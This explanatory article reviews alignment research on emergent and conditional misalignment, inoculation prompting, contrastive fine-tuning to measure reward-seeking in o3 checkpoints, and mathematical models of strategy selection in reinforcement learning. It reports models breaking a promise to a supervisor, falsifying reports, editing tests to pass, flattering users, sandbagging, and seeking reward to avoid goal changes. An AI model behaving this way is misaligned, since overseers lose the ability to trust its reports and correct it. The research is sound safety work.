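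A developer who knew that raters rewarded bluffs could try the same approach by adding an instruction such as "Give a confident answer even if you don't know" to the training prompts. Nobody has reported this experiment. The developer would have to know about the raters' weakness, but perhaps not in detail, since Tan and colleagues protected a model against a secret trigger phrase with an instruction that mentioned only "an unusual token".

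### Cues that bring the habit back

Even after inoculation, the habit can return when a prompt resembles the training data. Tan and colleagues could still get misaligned answers from an inoculated model by telling it that it writes insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues then found the same problem with several other remedies and called it "conditional misalignment".

| Training | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue from training |
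|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison | 0% misaligned | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions reworded to mention fishing, seafood or the sea |
| GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% helpful chat | Under 0.4% | 25.0% when told to format the answer like code |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chat examples | Almost none | 0.41% when told to format the answer like code |
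| GPT-4.1 on insecure code requested for teaching | Almost none | 7.1% when the question mentions preparing a class |

The second row is the most worrying for developers who rely on diluting bad data. When Dubiński and colleagues cut the share of insecure code from 90% to 20%, the rate with the cue fell only from 25.0% to 22.3%. A developer who asked only ordinary questions would have seen almost nothing wrong in either case. Training on helpful examples afterwards worked much better, but not completely.

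The result in the last row weakens the evidence from the original control experiment. A legitimate purpose stops the habit from spreading to ordinary questions, but GPT-4.1 is still misaligned in conversations that mention a similar purpose. GPT-4o showed only 0.3% misalignment in the equivalent test, so the effect varies between models.

Inoculated models can still show the bad behaviour when given prompts that seem harmless or even opposed to it. In one experiment, the training data included 90 answers to personal questions that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the same distinctive format as those answers. The researchers inoculated models by training them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and most then gave that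 name rarely or never. But when the instruction was restored, they gave it in nearly all their answers, and they gave it in many answers under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the random seed.

A different inoculation instruction, about a well-known person from the twentieth century, worked better. Hitler reappeared only when the new prompt was very close to the training prompt.

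Some training conditions also limit the spread. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them, a method called inoculation. When another model had written the training answers, the same instruction later produced misaligned responses to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written its own, the rate fell to 11.6%, and harmless or opposite instructions no longer had any effect. This matters because reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, and MacDiarmid and colleagues have used inoculation in Anthropic's production training. However, self-written answers helped much less with Qwen3-32B.

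Researchers have begun to predict which cues will bring a habit back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared a network's internal activity under new prompts with its activity under the inoculation instruction. More of the suppressed behaviour returned when the two were more similar, and this similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than the prompt's wording did. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found a similar sensitivity when the instruction contained an invented word, and the behaviour often returned even when the instruction was contradicted.

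Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tried to predict how far a habit would spread before training starts. They measured the habit's narrowness, which is how often a model shows it under the system prompt used in training minus the average rate under other prompts. For example, if a model mentions goblins in 90% of its answers under the training prompt and 30% under the others, the habit's narrowness is 60 points. Mentioning goblins was one of the four habits they studied, because OpenAI had rewarded metaphors about creatures in a "nerdy" version of its chatbot and then found goblins turning up in unsuitable conversations.

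Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models, using two base models, four habits and 15 system prompts. They also measured how far each prompt moved the base model's internal activity from its default state. Habits spread more widely when the training prompt left the model close to its default. The correlation between this distance and the narrowness of the habit was 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other, so distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in narrowness for the first and a third for the second.

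They also deliberately changed the distance by training a model so that its responses under a "playful" prompt matched its default responses. They then taught it to flatter users under that prompt. The narrowness of the flattery fell from 26.0 points to 5.6, which supports the idea that closeness to the default makes habits spread.

These results suggest that how far a habit spreads depends as much on the context of training as on its content. People usually compare chatbot responses in ordinary conversations, which are close to the model's default, so a model that learned to bluff there would probably bluff elsewhere too. A habit learned in an unusual coding environment might stay more contained, like much of the cheating in Anthropic's experiment. But Zhao and colleagues studied small models, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the rule leaves a lot of variation unexplained.

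### Would a few good examples be enough?

Some people in AI safety saw emergent misalignment as good news. If a few thousand lines of bad code can select a pretrained concept of badness, a modest number of good examples might select a pretrained concept of goodness, and developers wouldn't need examples for every situation. Astral Codex Ten names Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's best-known pessimists, among those who speculated along these lines.

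Good conduct in one area can apparently spread to others. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues repaired a model they had trained on insecure code. Training it on only 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment on their main test to 0.1%. The same number of examples of correct health advice, which is unrelated to the original fault, reduced it to 0.5%.

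However, the model had behaved well before the researchers trained it on insecure code, so the good examples may only have restored a character that OpenAI had already put a lot of work into. Restoring a character is easier than selecting the right one in the first place. The main test also contained no cues from the insecure code, and Dubiński and colleagues found that such cues still triggered bad behavior after 10,000 helpful examples.

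A harder test is whether a good character survives training that rewards the opposite. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used synthetic documents, sample answers and reinforcement learning to teach the open model gpt-oss-20b a written constitution that told it to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The training also taught the model to prefer American companies and certain cheeses, and afterwards it almost always did. They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems, and penalised it for answering the same kind of request in plain language.

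In the model trained without the constitution, the share of harmful answers to new requests of the mathematical kind rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. In the model trained with it, the share reached only 60%, but after 120 steps there was little difference between the two. A constitution without the rule against harm slowed the change about as much, so the delay didn't come from learning that rule in particular. Of the constitution-trained model's harmful answers, 92% came with reasoning that its rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the other model.

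Some of the good character survived, mostly on tasks unlike the ones where cheating was rewarded. In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded cheating in coding environments, and the constitution-trained models learned to cheat on similar tasks. But on written tasks that looked quite different, they still cheated less than the model without a constitution.

A small amount of good data can improve a model broadly because of associations the model learned in pretraining, and those same associations let a small amount of bad data make it worse, at least in some contexts. This makes the last stages of training especially important for developers, along with any cues that distinguish those stages from everyday use.

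It is less clear that these examples select the concept of goodness rather than the concept of what people approve of. In most of the experiments on broad misalignment, another language model judged the answers, and the bad ones were easy to recognise. A suggestion to rob a bank, for example, is bad and would also meet with disapproval. A character who only wanted to sound good would therefore pass too, and human writing contains many such characters.

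Training on candid answers to checkable questions might therefore select a character who is honest in general, or one who is honest only when somebody can check. The expert-checked questions suggested earlier would help distinguish the two, especially if researchers asked them with and without a sentence saying the answer will be graded. Tests of whether OpenAI's o3 follows its grader come closer to this, because what the grader would reward differs from what users and developers want.

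## Measuring whether OpenAI's o3 followed its grader

An easy way to look for approval-seeking is to tell a model that its answer will be graded, but a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to change what a model believes about its grader without mentioning grading in the prompt. They used it on checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to see whether the balance between intended behaviour and approval-seeking changed during reinforcement learning.

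### What counts as reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues consider a model more reward-seeking the more its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader prefers. The grader can be a reward model in training, an automatic scorer in a test, or a monitor in everyday use.

Earning a high reward isn't enough to make a model reward-seeking. A program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle and hit targets for points without ever finishing the race, but it had no concept of a grader. A coding model might similarly learn to skip every difficult test by reflex, which would be reward hacking but not reward-seeking. A reward-seeker may never cheat, because it will do honest work whenever it believes that scores best.

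Behaviour in training can't reveal a reward-seeker as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it is following its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a late checkpoint that was asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

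But a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show why it acted. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, while 39% to 42% ended in an action that seemed aimed at the grader. In other transcripts, the model considered so many theories about the test's purpose that nobody could tell which one had determined its answer. The team therefore asked whether the model would have behaved differently if it had believed that the grader rewarded something else.

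### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Their method, contrastive synthetic document fine-tuning, starts with a description of a fictional world. In one world, OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, but OpenAI's leadership wants programmers to use longer for-loops. A language model turns this description into thousands of blog posts, memos, news stories and academic papers. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on these documents using ordinary next-word prediction.

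They fine-tune a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped. Both copies then get the same programming tasks, and the prompts say nothing about what the grader or leadership wants. The measure is

gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and leadership wants loops) − (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants loops and leadership wants comprehensions).

Some invented figures show how the gap separates policies that ordinary training could not.

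| What the policy follows | Comprehensions in the first copy | Comprehensions in the second copy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
| Leadership | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| Its own habits | 70% | 70% | 0 |

Højmark and colleagues usually report the gap in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because percentages have little room to move near 0% and 100%. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 75% is as large as one from 90% to about 96%, since both triple the odds.

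The documents describe what the grader and leadership reward, but never how AI models respond. If they had shown models writing comprehensions, the fine-tuned copy might simply have imitated them. Each side of the conflict had about 4,600 documents totaling roughly 10 million tokens, so neither had an advantage from more text.

The researchers first tried documents about only one party's preferences, which didn't work. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law that required comprehensions. The model started writing comprehensions because it inferred that leadership would want to comply with the law. A model that cares only about its users could make a similar inference from the grader's preferences. Putting the grader in direct conflict with the users or the developers rules out this explanation.

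Comparing two copies also removes effects they share. If reading about comprehensions makes both copies use them 10 points more often, the gap between them stays the same.

### Why the prompt can't do the job

A model might not believe the grader's preference if the prompt simply stated it, though that would be much easier to do. The preferences in these experiments are false and rather silly, such as leadership's strict policy on for-loops. The model might also suspect a test and give the answer it thought the testers wanted.

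The team tried the less resource-intensive method anyway. When they explicitly instructed a model to please one party, the method identified that party correctly. It gave inconsistent results for the o3 checkpoints without such an instruction. When the user's message described the conflict, the gap between the grader and users was 56 points for an early checkpoint and 69 for a late one. When the system or developer instructions described the conflict, the early checkpoint had the larger gap.

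Højmark and colleagues conclude that the prompt method can detect reward-seeking but can't measure its growth. Part of their argument is circular, because they expected reward-seeking to rise during training and treat the lack of a clear rise as evidence against the method. They acknowledge that the results would also be flat if reward-seeking hadn't increased.

A better reason to distrust the method, whatever the true trend, is that one irrelevant line reversed its result for GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model. In two comparisons with the conflict in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points. After the researchers added the line, a short label hinting that the task had a hidden purpose, it went against the grader by 9 and 5 points.

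### Checking the method on known targets

To test the fine-tuning method, the team needed models whose targets they already knew. They made three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, training each to satisfy one party: the grader, users or leadership. For each version, they put the model in a workspace where the three parties' demands conflicted and told it which party to satisfy. They kept the runs in which it did so, rewrote the reasoning to remove the instruction, and fine-tuned the model on the edited runs.

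On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three versions. For example, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over the user by 81 points.

The results were less clear on three other coding evaluations, where the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the training, which only partly overcame the original gpt-oss-120b's preference for the grader. That is plausible, since the training moved the gap towards users on all four evaluations. The result also shows that a small gap is hard to interpret on its own. If the grader's documents happened to be more persuasive than the users', every model would seem to lean towards the grader. Changes between two versions of a model are more reliable evidence, because both versions read the same documents.

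Another check used gpt-oss-120b and another open model, Kimi K2.5, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks with reinforcement learning. Both models had learned to pass the tests by editing the files that contained them. Højmark and colleagues then measured the gap on list comprehensions, averaged over the grader's three opponents: users, leadership and European law.

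| Model | Gap before training that rewarded cheating | Gap after it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing tests. A model that had learned only to edit tests would have no reason to change how it writes lists when its beliefs about the grader change, so the increase suggests that the models learned something more general about pleasing graders. Redwood independently had the impression that gpt-oss-120b adopted reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5, which agrees with the measurement, although two models are too few to establish much of a pattern.

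### Loops, quotation marks and errors in o3

The o3 checkpoints came from four stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. None of them is the model OpenAI released. For each checkpoint, the team tested three choices of style: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and code that catches errors or code that stops on them. The team tested each choice in two directions for each of the six pairings of the four parties, which took 36 fine-tuned copies per checkpoint.

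Each copy then went through 14 coding evaluations. In ten of them, the programming task involved a dilemma, such as whether to falsify a compliance report or disable a monitor, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

The average gap in the grader's favour across all 14 evaluations grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. The table gives the estimated probability that the gap grew, for the four ordinary evaluations and for the average.

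| Evaluation | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against European law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding with a promise to a supervisor | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Longer programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The trend is clear on average but has exceptions. On the ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank. In the ten added evaluations, 20 of the 30 comparisons involving the grader had a probability above 0.95.

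These probabilities also leave out variation between fine-tuning runs. They account for the limited number of responses from each copy, but each result comes from a single run. When the researchers repeated one setting five times with a smaller model and an earlier version of the method, the final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%. That is reassuring, but any two of the five runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so fully independent runs would probably vary more.

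Comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The probability that the gap grew was 0.623 for users against leadership and 0.835 for leadership against European law. It was 0.980 for users against European law, which means this gap probably grew, though not by much. The late checkpoints had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to every authority in the documents.

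### A promise to a supervisor

Using the wrong quotation marks is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested whether beliefs about the grader could affect honesty. They wrote documents about tasks that an agent can finish only by secretly breaking a rule. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty, while leadership wants the task finished.

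The model then received a programming task that required a restricted editing tool. To get the necessary permissions, it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use that tool, so it could finish the task only by breaking its promise.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards completion and leadership wants honesty | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants completion |
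|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

When the early checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded completion, its odds of breaking its promise roughly doubled. For the late checkpoint, the same belief multiplied the odds by nearly 70.

The late checkpoint kept its promise when it believed that leadership wanted the task finished, but usually broke it when it believed that leadership demanded honesty, so the 9% doesn't show that the model was generally honest. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an especially clear example, the model recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that such responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass, made the promise and broke it.

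In a second evaluation, the model could falsify a regulatory report to avoid bad consequences. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

We can't use these percentages to estimate how often the original checkpoints would break a promise. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after reading either set of documents than before, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty. That effect matters less when comparing the two beliefs, since both copies read about honesty. The documents also described situations much like the one in the test, which may have made it unusually easy for the model to apply what it had read.

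The late checkpoint's rate of 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents. Only the belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour much. Documents saying that the grader rewarded completion may have had little effect because the checkpoint had already learned to expect this from graders.

### Other explanations for the trend

The later checkpoints might have followed the grader more often just because they thought about it more often. In their reasoning, later checkpoints mentioned the documents more, and they almost always brought up the grader's preferences rather than those of the other parties. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, because even among the longest traces on the ten added evaluations, the share that mentioned the documents' claims rose from about 1% to 11%.

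To allow for this, the team looked only at responses whose reasoning recalled the documents correctly. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each of the grader's opponents. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses on any of the ten added evaluations, and none on several.

A model that thinks about its grader more often is more reward-seeking by the team's definition, because its behaviour depends more on its beliefs about the grader. The reason a model favours its grader could still matter to a developer, because a model that rarely thinks of users might need only a reminder, while one that considers both users and the grader and chooses the grader needs different priorities.

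The word "grader" may also be more closely associated with code than "leadership" or "European law" is. As models get better at programming, they could become more likely to bring up ideas connected with it. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely associated with code, but they have not yet done so. The rise seen in evaluations built around ethical conflicts is weak evidence against this explanation, since those tasks involve code too.

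Models might also notice that someone has planted the beliefs. The researchers used automatic scorers to search about 80,000 responses for signs of doubt, then read the most suspicious ones. They found one case, in which a model trained to cheat wrote that the information about grading might be a red herring. Such a search can find only doubts that a model writes down, and more capable models may be better at spotting false beliefs.

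The measurement also assumes that fine-tuning changes the intended belief and little else. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up post by members of the team, describes a case where this assumption failed. To see whether Kimi K2.5 would deliberately do badly on a test, they taught it that developers would erase some of its knowledge if it scored too highly. Sometimes the model instead concluded that the developers had already erased the knowledge, and it did badly because it believed it was no longer capable of doing well. The post suggests comparing the original and fine-tuned models on a wide range of unrelated prompts, which the team hasn't done on a large scale.

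Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training settings many times before the method worked reliably. If researchers at another laboratory found no gap in their own model, they might not know whether the model ignored its grader or had not learned what the documents said.

### Approval as an end or a means

Even a perfect measurement of the gap wouldn't explain why a model follows its grader. The model might seek approval for its own sake, which researchers call terminal reward-seeking, or as a means to something else, such as keeping developers from changing its goals, which is instrumental reward-seeking. The schemers that Carlsmith describes are instrumental reward-seekers.

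Instrumental and terminal reward-seekers both do what they believe the grader rewards, so they produce the same gap. To tell them apart, the follow-up post proposes changing a different belief by fine-tuning one copy of the model on documents saying that a grader's verdict affects what the model can do later, and another on documents saying that it doesn't. The second copy should stop following the grader if the model is an instrumental reward-seeker, and keep following it if the model is a terminal one.

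According to the post, today's reward-seeking is more likely to be terminal. The o3 results don't test this, and asking the model is unlikely to settle it, because a model hiding its motive would have reason to give the reassuring answer.

### Separating what training could not

The o3 experiment gets around the ambiguity theorems without contradicting them. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner that can't distinguish two targets from its data must fail for at least one of them, whatever its inductive bias. But a developer can use evidence from outside the training data to find out afterwards which target the learner picked up. Changing a model's beliefs about its grader creates situations in which the two targets lead to different behaviour. The method doesn't require the network to contain a reward function, because it compares only the behaviour of two copies of the model.

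This test can distinguish some policies but not others. In the bluffing example, researchers could tell the model in one copy of the task that the grader rewards admissions of ignorance and users want a best guess, and say the reverse in the other copy. A model that bluffs to please its grader would bluff more in the second copy. The bluffing rate would be about the same in both copies for a model that bluffs by reflex, and also for a candid model that admits ignorance. A small difference between the copies therefore doesn't show that the model behaves well, and researchers would also have to check how often it bluffs in each.

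The rising gap shows that pretraining alone doesn't determine what a model has learned. All the checkpoints came from the same run, so reinforcement learning is the most likely reason the late ones were more sensitive to the grader. This could have happened in at least two ways. If the grader always rewarded what OpenAI intended, the data couldn't favour approval over goodness, and the shift would reflect the inductive bias of the training process. If the grader sometimes rewarded the wrong thing, as in the flawed environments that Qi and colleagues used, the data favoured approval. Redwood's grader clearly did reward the wrong thing, because it accepted solutions that worked by editing the tests. The measurements don't show which explanation applies to o3.

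The trend also comes from a single reinforcement learning run, so it can't show how consistently training produces reward-seeking across runs with different seeds.

### Would broader training data remove it?

When a model learns the wrong target, developers usually add examples in which the right and wrong targets differ. For example, if a game-playing agent has learned to run right instead of collecting the coin, developers can move the coin to the left. Højmark and colleagues argue that this remedy alone may not work against reward-seeking, because a grader scores the new examples too.

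On any set of graded tasks, no policy can score higher than one that always does what the grader scores highest. A policy that does what the developers intended can match that score only if the grader is right on every task. Graded data can therefore never favour the intended policy over the one that follows the grader, however much data there is and however many subjects it covers. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* makes the same point when it says that developers cannot reward a model for not trying to earn reward.

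However, a real reward-seeker will sometimes misjudge what its grader wants, and it may then score lower than a model that simply does the task. Training would then discourage reward-seeking on that task, although it might only teach the model to guess better. The argument also shows only that the data don't favour the intended policy, not that training will select reward-seeking. When the two policies score equally, the choice still depends on inductive bias. *Physics of RL*, a post about a mathematical toy model, hypothesises that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. If so, broader data would make training less likely to select the intended policy.

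Developers have other kinds of data, though, and the team's experiments suggest that these can help. The version of gpt-oss-120b trained to please users learned from sample runs in which it did what the user wanted despite having information that the grader would reward something else. After that training, the gap moved towards users on all four evaluations. Sample answers can demonstrate giving up a grader's approval, which rewards can't teach because they reinforce only what the grader approves of. The change was incomplete, and nobody knows whether it would survive a long run of reinforcement learning afterwards.

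The follow-up post also considers inoculation prompting, which here would mean telling the model during training that the developers intend the rewarded behaviour, even if it doesn't look that way. The model would then never earn a reward for knowingly going against their wishes. The post predicts that this would slow the growth of reward-seeking but not stop it. If the model hadn't noticed any conflict between the reward and the developers' wishes, the instruction might even backfire by pointing one out.

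## Mathematical models of which strategy reinforcement learning selects

The ambiguity theorems can show that two policies fit the same data, but not which one a finite training run will produce. Several researchers have tried to predict this with small mathematical models of reinforcement learning. Most of these models represent a chatbot as a mixture of strategies, such as doing what users want or doing what the grader seems to want, and describe how training changes the share of each.

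### Growth at a rate set by reward

The simplest model comes from evolutionary biology, where its name is replicator dynamics. Let pᵢ be the share of responses in which the chatbot uses strategy i, rᵢ the average reward for that strategy, and r̄ the average reward over all responses. The share changes according to

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

A strategy that earns more than average therefore spreads, and one that earns less dies out. Dividing both sides by pᵢ gives the rate of change of log pᵢ, which is rᵢ − r̄. If we subtract the same expression for another strategy j, r̄ cancels and leaves

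d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = rᵢ − rⱼ.

So the log ratio of two strategies changes at the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the ratio never changes.

Suppose a model starts out pursuing goodness in 4% of its responses and approval in 1%, and the other 95% earn no reward. If both strategies earn a reward of 1, training makes both more common but keeps the ratio between them at 4 to 1. The model ends up pursuing goodness in 80% of its responses and approval in 20%.

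If the grader sometimes marks a good response as wrong, goodness might earn 0.95 on average while approval-seeking still earns 1. The log ratio of goodness to approval-seeking then starts at ln 4, or about 1.39, and falls by 0.05 per unit of time, so the two strategies are equal after 1.39/0.05, or about 28, units.

| Time | Goodness and approval-seeking with equal rewards | Goodness and approval-seeking with a flawed grader | Average reward with a flawed grader |
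|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% and 1% | 4% and 1% | 0.05 |
| 7.5 | 79% and 20% | 72% and 26% | 0.95 |
| 28 | 80% and 20% | 50% and 50% | 0.98 |
| 60 | 80% and 20% | 17% and 83% | 0.99 |
| 120 | 80% and 20% | 1% and 99% | 1.00 |

With the flawed grader, goodness peaks at about 72% and then declines. A developer who watched only the average reward would see it rise quickly to 0.95 and then slowly to 1, and nearly all of the decline in goodness happens during the slow rise.

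The time until the strategies are level is the logarithm of the starting ratio divided by the difference in reward. Halving the grader's error rate would double that time. To double it with a better starting model instead, the developer would have to raise the ratio from 4:1 to 16:1, and doubling it again would take 256:1. In this model, raising the starting ratio lengthens the delay, but each equal increase adds less time.

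Under the replicator equation, each strategy's share at time t is proportional to pᵢ(0) exp(rᵢt). Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula, with 1/β in place of t, for the best policy under a penalty for straying from the reference model. The penalty therefore has the same effect as stopping training at t = 1/β. With β = 0.1, the best policy in the flawed-grader example would be about 71% goodness and 29% approval-seeking, and extra training would not increase the approval-seeking share.

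### When the more common strategy pulls ahead

Plain policy gradient, a basic method of reinforcement learning, gives a different answer when rewards are equal. In the usual version, each strategy has an adjustable score θᵢ, and its share is exp(θᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(θ) over all strategies. This way of turning scores into probabilities is called softmax. Training moves the scores in the direction that raises the average reward fastest, which works out as

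dθᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

Replicator dynamics would result if each score changed by rᵢ − r̄, without the factor pᵢ. The factor appears because a strategy earns credit only when the model tries it. For two strategies with the same reward r,

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = (pᵢ − pⱼ)(r − r̄).

As long as some useless responses remain, r is greater than r̄. If strategy i is the more common of the two, the right-hand side is then positive and strategy i's lead grows.

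*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of a single rewarded sample. At the example's shares of 4% and 1%, one success raises either strategy's share by nearly the same proportion, and by slightly more for the rarer one. But the model tries goodness four times as often, so goodness has about four times as many successes.

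If we treat all the useless responses as one option, then by the time they have shrunk to 1% of responses, goodness has about 98% and approval-seeking has under 1%. Under replicator dynamics, the split at that point would be 79% and 20%. If approval-seeking had started at 4% instead of goodness, it would have ended with about 98%.

A head start also lasts much longer under plain policy gradient when the grader is flawed. By a rough calculation, approval-seeking would need thousands of time units, rather than 28, to catch up with goodness. Learning is slower in general, but goodness takes only about four times as long to reach half of all responses. Approval-seeking takes so much longer to catch up because it becomes so rare that its slightly higher reward hardly ever affects training.

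Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects its alignment afterwards, simulated these dynamics. Its post includes a proof that the more common of two equally good strategies keeps pulling ahead. Geodesic credits Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) with the first such proof.

Real training estimates each update from a limited number of sampled responses, so the updates are partly random. Geodesic simulated many runs that all began with equal shares of two equally rewarded strategies. Some runs ended up using mostly one strategy and some mostly the other, depending on which the model happened to sample early on. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced the spread between runs. In this model, the training method itself produces practical underdetermination, even though every run has the same starting point and reward.

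In another simulation, a faithful strategy solved 80% of the tasks and a cheat passed all of them. The model learned to cheat when both strategies started at the same share. If cheating started out rare, the model learned the faithful strategy first and switched to cheating only if training went on long enough. With small batches, the model in some runs found the cheat early by chance and adopted it, even from starting points that were safe on average.

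The third simulation most closely resembles the choice between goodness and approval. In it, a model has an aligned motive and a misaligned one, which do equally well in training but differently in new situations. Runs that began with different mixtures of the two had identical success rates throughout training. Afterwards, only the run that had started with more of the aligned motive did well in the new situations.

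But the two motives may not earn exactly the same reward. Geodesic points out that a scheming motive has some chance of defecting, so it may be slightly worse at producing the rewarded action. An honest motive might then gain on it even if it starts out much weaker. The flawed grader, however, gives approval-seeking a similar small, steady advantage over goodness, so the equations alone don't determine whether the better motive wins.

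### Why varied tasks might favour a general strategy

The mathematical models so far involve a single task. *Physics of RL* adds more tasks and lets the model being trained improve with practice. On each attempt, the model either reasons about how to earn reward or doesn't. It has a separate skill level for each approach, which rises as it uses that approach. Both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score, so reward-seeking is never the only way to succeed.

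On one task, reward-seeking can win in two ways. It may earn more reward from the start and spread before the direct approach catches up, or it may start level but improve faster.

When training covers many tasks, practice on one can also help on others. In an invented example, training consists of 1,000 updates. A local habit, such as remembering the format of one test file, benefits only from updates on its own task. A general strategy, such as working out what the grader checks, also gets a tenth of the benefit of each update on the other tasks. With a single task, both benefit from all 1,000 updates. With 100 tasks and 10 updates on each, a local habit benefits from 10 updates, while the general strategy gets the equivalent of 10 + 0.1 × 990 = 109 updates on every task.

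The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more tasks it takes for reinforcement learning to select it. In the toy model, the required number of tasks plotted against the starting frequency is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so making reward-seeking ten times rarer multiplies that number by a roughly constant factor. A low starting frequency therefore does not guarantee safety if developers keep adding tasks.

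The pattern held in simulations where tasks differed and learning transferred more between similar tasks, as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the direct skills.

The second condition is open to doubt. A commenter on the post pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. The commenter also suggested that reward-seeking might depend on local skill, since knowing what a grader checks doesn't help a model that can't write the program. Learning both would then be harder than improving the skill alone. The post considers a version in which reward-seeking benefits from local skill but not the reverse, and predicts that this would make reward-seeking more likely. That version doesn't account for the added difficulty of learning the extra strategy, though.

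A more recent framework makes a similar prediction. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 3 December 2026), Teun van der Weij, Paul Schindler and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce "Trait Selection Decomposition", which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

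Neither model shows that reinforcement learning will select reward-seeking in particular. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that do as well as possible in training, and that it has no special advantage over the others. The essay adds that inoculation prompting could let aligned motives do nearly as well.

### Traits that spread without being rewarded

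Training can also change traits that the grader ignores. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes a similar process in language models, called hitchhiking, in which a trait becomes more or less common because it tends to appear in the same responses as something that earns reward.

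They measure it with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. Let s be the amount of some trait in a response and T its average over all the model's responses. After one training step, each response is ω times as probable as before. The average value of ω is 1, because probabilities must still add up to 1. If the trait of a given response never changes, the new average is the old average of ωs, so

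ΔT = average of ωs − (average of ω)(average of s) = Cov(ω, s).

The covariance is positive if responses with more of the trait tend to become more probable. Suppose 30% of a chatbot's answers have a confident tone, and one training step makes those answers 1.2 times as probable on average. The average of ωs is then 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36, so the covariance is 0.36 − 0.30 = 0.06. The share of confident answers rises to 36%, whether or not the grader scores tone.

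Replicator dynamics is the special case in which the trait is "uses strategy i" and training makes each response more probable in proportion to its advantage. The covariance is then proportional to pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), as in the replicator equation.

The equation needs a second term for traits inside the network, such as how strongly a certain feature activates, because training can change how the network represents a response as well as how often the network writes it. This term is the average of ωΔs, where Δs is the change in the trait for a given response.

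Hitchhiking can produce approval-seeking even with a perfect grader. If responses that flatter the user are also correct more often, rewarding correctness will make flattery more common. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for the unwanted trait from the reward. But the developer needs a reliable way to score the trait, and the model can then learn to satisfy that score too.

### Tests on language models

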